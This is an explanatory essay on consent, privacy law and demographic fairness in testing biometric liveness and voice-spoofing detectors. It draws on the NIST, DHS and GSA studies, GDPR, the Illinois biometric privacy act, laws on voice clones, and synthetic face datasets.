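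The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition with photos of people who were never asked for their consent. Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont criticised this in Slate in 2019, and Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* summarises their findings, which drew partly on freedom-of-information requests. The photos included exploited children, visa applicants, people who had been arrested but not yet tried, and people who had died. In one collection of mugshots, 47.5% of the photos showed Black people, who make up 12.6% of the US population. NIST also lets companies and individuals download some of its collections.

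NIST replied that it used other agencies' data in line with human-subjects review and the relevant regulations. It said the pictures of exploited children had stayed at DHS, which wanted to know whether the software could help its investigations.

Removing names from the photos doesn't make them anonymous, as Watson calls them, when software can match a face to other pictures of the same person. The critics' objection is therefore stronger for the collections that people can download, because NIST can't control what happens to the copies, than for photos that stay on NIST's computers. NIST used those photos to discover that many algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to falsely match Black or East Asian faces than white ones. Few volunteer studies would be large enough to measure such rare errors.

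The three critics want more regulation rather than more diverse collections, and they want ethicists and advocates for the affected groups to write the policies. The people in the photos would then have someone to represent them, but they would not have an individual choice.

### Audiobook readers and their clones

The voices in ASVspoof 5 come from LibriVox, whose volunteers place their recordings in the public domain. Anyone may copy or alter these recordings for any purpose, including a commercial one, without asking. The readers gave up their copyright, but that is weak evidence that they agreed to have their voices cloned, since many recorded their books before a few seconds of speech was enough to clone a voice.

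Wang and colleagues count about 815,000 spoofed recordings and 1,922 speakers in the collection, an average of 424 fakes per speaker. The average per cloned voice may be higher, because the contributors may not have cloned every speaker. A LibriVox reader who objects could ask the site to remove a book, but researchers would still have the copies and fakes they have already downloaded.

The risk to any one LibriVox reader is probably small, since the genuine recordings were already public and a criminal could clone voices directly from them. Still, the organisers of a future contest could announce their plans on the LibriVox forum and leave out anyone who objects. Losing a few dozen of nearly 2,000 speakers would hardly affect the results.

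### European data protection rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, treats some personal data as especially sensitive, including biometric data used to identify a particular person and data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. An ordinary photo becomes biometric data when software turns it into an embedding to recognise someone.

A liveness check that only decides whether a face is real may fall outside the biometric rule, because it doesn't identify anyone. The photos are still personal data, and if the tester records each volunteer's ethnicity to check for unfair errors, the stricter rules for sensitive data apply to that record. Age and sex don't count as sensitive data.

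The GDPR forbids using sensitive data unless an exception applies. The safest exception for a laboratory test is explicit consent, which the University of Cagliari says it obtained from everyone in the test data for its LivDet liveness competition. Another exception covers data that people have plainly made public themselves. It might apply to audiobook readers, but the tester would still need a lawful basis for using the recordings.

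There is also an exception for scientific research, but it depends on EU or national law and requires safeguards, such as collecting no more data than necessary. German law, for example, allows research with sensitive data without consent if the researcher's interest substantially outweighs that of the person whose data is used. A university measuring bias in liveness checks has a better claim to this exception than a vendor preparing a product for certification.

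Volunteers can withdraw consent at any time, and can then usually have their data deleted. A research project may refuse if deletion would make its work impossible or seriously harm it. A fake that still identifies a volunteer is probably that volunteer's data too, so a tester should record whose face went into each one. If a laboratory has morphed one volunteer's face with those of ten others and that volunteer withdraws, it may have to delete all ten morphs as well as the original photos.

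### The Illinois biometric privacy act

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 applies to private companies and organisations that collect voiceprints or scans of face geometry. They must tell people in writing what they are collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. They must also publish a schedule for deleting the data within three years of their last contact with the person. The Act excludes photographs, but courts have allowed claims over face scans made from photographs.

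Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has no general exception for research, and people can sue under it without showing that they lost money. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A company that negligently scanned 500 volunteers in Illinois without releases could owe $500,000. Until an amendment in August 2024, it might have owed that much again for each further round of scans. The amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method and confirms that a release can be signed electronically.

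The Act doesn't cover government agencies such as NIST, or banks subject to federal financial privacy law. Some universities have also escaped claims because handling student loans brings them under the same federal law. Claims can also fail because of where the events took place. IBM gathered a million faces from Flickr and other public websites, without asking the people shown, to make recognition software fairer. Illinois residents sued Microsoft and Amazon for downloading the collection, but a federal court in Seattle ruled for the companies in 2022 because the relevant events had not taken place mainly in Illinois.

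### Laws on cloned voices and likenesses

Newer laws deal with the imitation itself. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice, including simulations of it. It prohibits making an unauthorised imitation available to the public. Playing a clone to a private test system should therefore not break the law, but publishing the recording might. The Act exempts scholarship and news to the extent that the US Constitution protects them. It also prohibits distributing software whose main purpose is to imitate people without permission, which is a reason to be careful about releasing attack tools.

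California and New York have restricted vague contracts for digital replicas since January 2025. Their rules cover replicas that do work a person would otherwise have done, so the rules are more likely to affect a voice actor hired for a test than an ordinary volunteer. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would create a federal right over digital replicas.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required professional users of AI to disclose deepfakes. A test collection that labels its fakes would normally meet this duty, but a laboratory that posts a sample video online should label the video too.

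### Errors by age, skin tone and sex

The clearest difference in the DHS tests was by age. In the liveness part of the 2024 demonstration, which had 661 volunteers, active checks wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over, according to Biometric Update. The difference was statistically significant in 10 of the 12 combinations of system and phone type. Older volunteers may have had more trouble following the instructions or holding the phone correctly, in which case better instructions could help more than better detection software.

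Biometric Update reports that the active checks had no consistent differences by sex, race or skin tone. Among the 15 passive checks, one or two had a significant difference for each demographic category. These differences may be little more than chance. If DHS used the usual 5% significance level without correcting for repeated comparisons, about one in 20 fair systems would appear unfair, so one among 15 would not be surprising.

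The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for US agencies, paid for a larger study, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024). Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues had 3,991 people photograph their identity cards and faces with their own phones. They tested five products and called a product inequitable if its error rate for any group differed too much from its average.

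One product rejected 15.8% of genuine users overall, but more than 21.3% of Black participants and of people with the darkest skin tones. Another rejected unusually few Asian American and Pacific Islander participants. The study highlighted no differences by sex or age. These error rates cover the whole process, so the document check or face matching could be the cause instead of the liveness check.

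Two products counted as equitable, but one had an average error rate of 14.3%, and each group's rate was allowed to differ from that average by up to 7.9 points. The product could have rejected 7% of one group and 22% of another and still passed.

Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026), in *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, studied only liveness checks. They used CeFA, a dataset of 1,607 people, and kept all Central Asian faces out of the training data.

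| Model | Group | Attacks missed (APCER) | Genuine images rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | African | 1.26% | 1.45% |
| ViT-Tiny | East Asian | 0.00% | 0.81% |
| ViT-Tiny | Central Asian | 0.07% | 2.04% |
| DeiT-S | African | 0.60% | 0.73% |
| DeiT-S | East Asian | 0.60% | 0.47% |
| DeiT-S | Central Asian | 0.00% | 2.89% |

Both models rejected Central Asian faces most often, which suggests that a check works less well for people missing from its training data. A third model, ResNet18, rejected 10.44% of Central Asian faces. The threshold explains much of the gap between ResNet18 and DeiT-S, although Ntung and colleagues partly credit the design of DeiT-S for its lower rate. ResNet18's equal error rate was only 1.9%, apparently on the same images, compared with 0.86% for DeiT-S. With a better threshold, ResNet18 could have rejected far fewer people, but it would have missed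 a few attacks.

### Why both users and victims must be diverse

An average error rate can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose a bank's liveness check has an error rate of 0.5% for a group that makes up 90% of its customers, and 5.5% for a group that makes up the other 10%. The overall rate is 1%, which is what DHS asked vendors to aim for, but people in the smaller group are 11 times as likely to be wrongly turned away.

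Testing with varied genuine users would expose that problem, but it would not show whether some groups are less protected against attacks. ViT-Tiny missed 1.26% of attacks that used African faces and none that used East Asian faces, so a test with only East Asian victims would have given it an APCER of 0%. This result is fragile, because retraining the model could change its accuracy by several points and many of the images show the same people. But a physical cause is plausible. Ntung and colleagues cite estimates that darker skin reflects 30% to 50% less light, which could weaken the fine texture that a detector uses to tell skin from paper.

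In the face-matching part of the DHS demonstration, which had 1,633 paid volunteers, impostors from the same demographic group as their victim succeeded ten times as often as impostors chosen at random. A tester who pairs attackers and victims at random will therefore underestimate how often attacks that rely on the attacker's own face succeed.

### Fairness needs data that privacy would leave out

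A test needs more people to detect a smaller difference in error rates between groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 9% and 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 160 people in each group. Detecting a difference between 2% and 4% requires about 1,140 in each, so comparing five ethnic groups would require about 5,700 people. The DHS liveness test was large enough to find the gap between age groups but could easily have missed a smaller gap between skin tones.

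The tester must also know each person's race or skin tone, the kind of information that privacy law is meant to limit. GSA warned applicants that they might be ineligible or go unpaid if they chose "prefer not to answer" for the required demographic questions. This made its data more complete but pressured people to disclose their race. DHS let volunteers refuse the skin measurement, but this could bias the results if people with a particular skin tone refuse more often.

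Some fixes for unfairness also need sensitive data from every user. Ntung and colleagues brightened African subjects' images more than other people's before giving them to the models. A bank that did the same would have to ask for each customer's ethnicity or guess it from a photo.

Collections of real faces tend to be either large or properly consensual. These are some of those that Ramoly and colleagues compare:

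| Collection | People | Source of genuine faces | Consensual and GDPR-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECOD-MPAD | 45 | Recorded by researchers | Yes |
| SOTERIA | 70 | Recorded by researchers | Yes |
| CeFA | 1,607 | Recorded by researchers | No |
| CelebA-Spoof | about 10,000 | Taken from the web | No |
| WFAS | 148,000 | Taken from the web | No |

Ramoly and colleagues were presenting their own collection, SOTERIA, so they had a reason to stress the faults of other collections. SOTERIA has a weakness too, since most of its volunteers were in their twenties and lighter skin tones were the most common. Web photos are poorly suited to testing fairness because, as IDSL (the SAIC laboratory that tests for DHS) points out, they usually lack reliable demographic information.

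Careful data handling can reduce the conflict. In the GSA study, vendors received people's pictures and had to delete them within 24 hours. GSA gave outside analysts only de-identified data and has to destroy certain research records after six years. NIST's method is safer because vendors never receive the photos, so they don't have to be trusted to delete them. But it doesn't suit a study like GSA's, which tested the whole process on people's own phones.

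### Synthetic people

Privacy is a main argument for synthetic faces. *SynthASpoof* (2023) notes that the creators of several large face collections, including MS-Celeb-1M and MegaFace, withdrew them mainly over privacy and consent. It offers 25,000 computer-generated faces instead, with about 79,000 attacks made from them. *FaceSpoofLDM* describes a program that generates both attacks and stand-ins for genuine images for chosen demographic groups, so a developer could fill gaps in a dataset without recruiting anyone.

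*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) used synthetic faces to measure how blur and other image defects affect face matching for different groups. False matches tended to be most common for Black people, especially Black women, in line with earlier research.

Generated faces are much less useful for measuring how fairly a liveness check treats genuine users. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that a check wrongly rejects, so measuring it requires real people in front of a camera. A generated face is itself a false input, and a check that rejects one may be working correctly. Similarly, a detector of spoofed speech ought to reject a synthetic voice.

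Synthetic people are a better choice for attacks. A printed photo of a generated face is the same type of attack as a printed photo of a real one, so a tester can measure APCER across many skin tones and ages without imitating a real person. The print may contain traces of the generator that make it easier to detect, so the tester should compare some of the results with attacks made from consenting volunteers.

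Using generated faces doesn't remove the consent problem entirely, because generators learn from real faces. The makers of StyleGAN, a well-known face generator, trained it on Flickr photos without asking the people in them. Generators can also occasionally produce a face very close to one in their training data.

Synthetic data still has limited practical value. Ramoly and colleagues call the results from SynthASpoof "promising yet unsatisfactory". Petersen (2024) reports in *New DHS Study Evaluates Privacy Risks Posed by Biometrics Research Support System* that DHS chose data from real operations for a newer research system because of the limitations of synthetic data. The department removes identifying details that the research doesn't need and restricts access, but it is again using data from people who never volunteered. A liveness test can avoid this by paying volunteers to be the genuine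 users and using synthetic identities for most of the victims.
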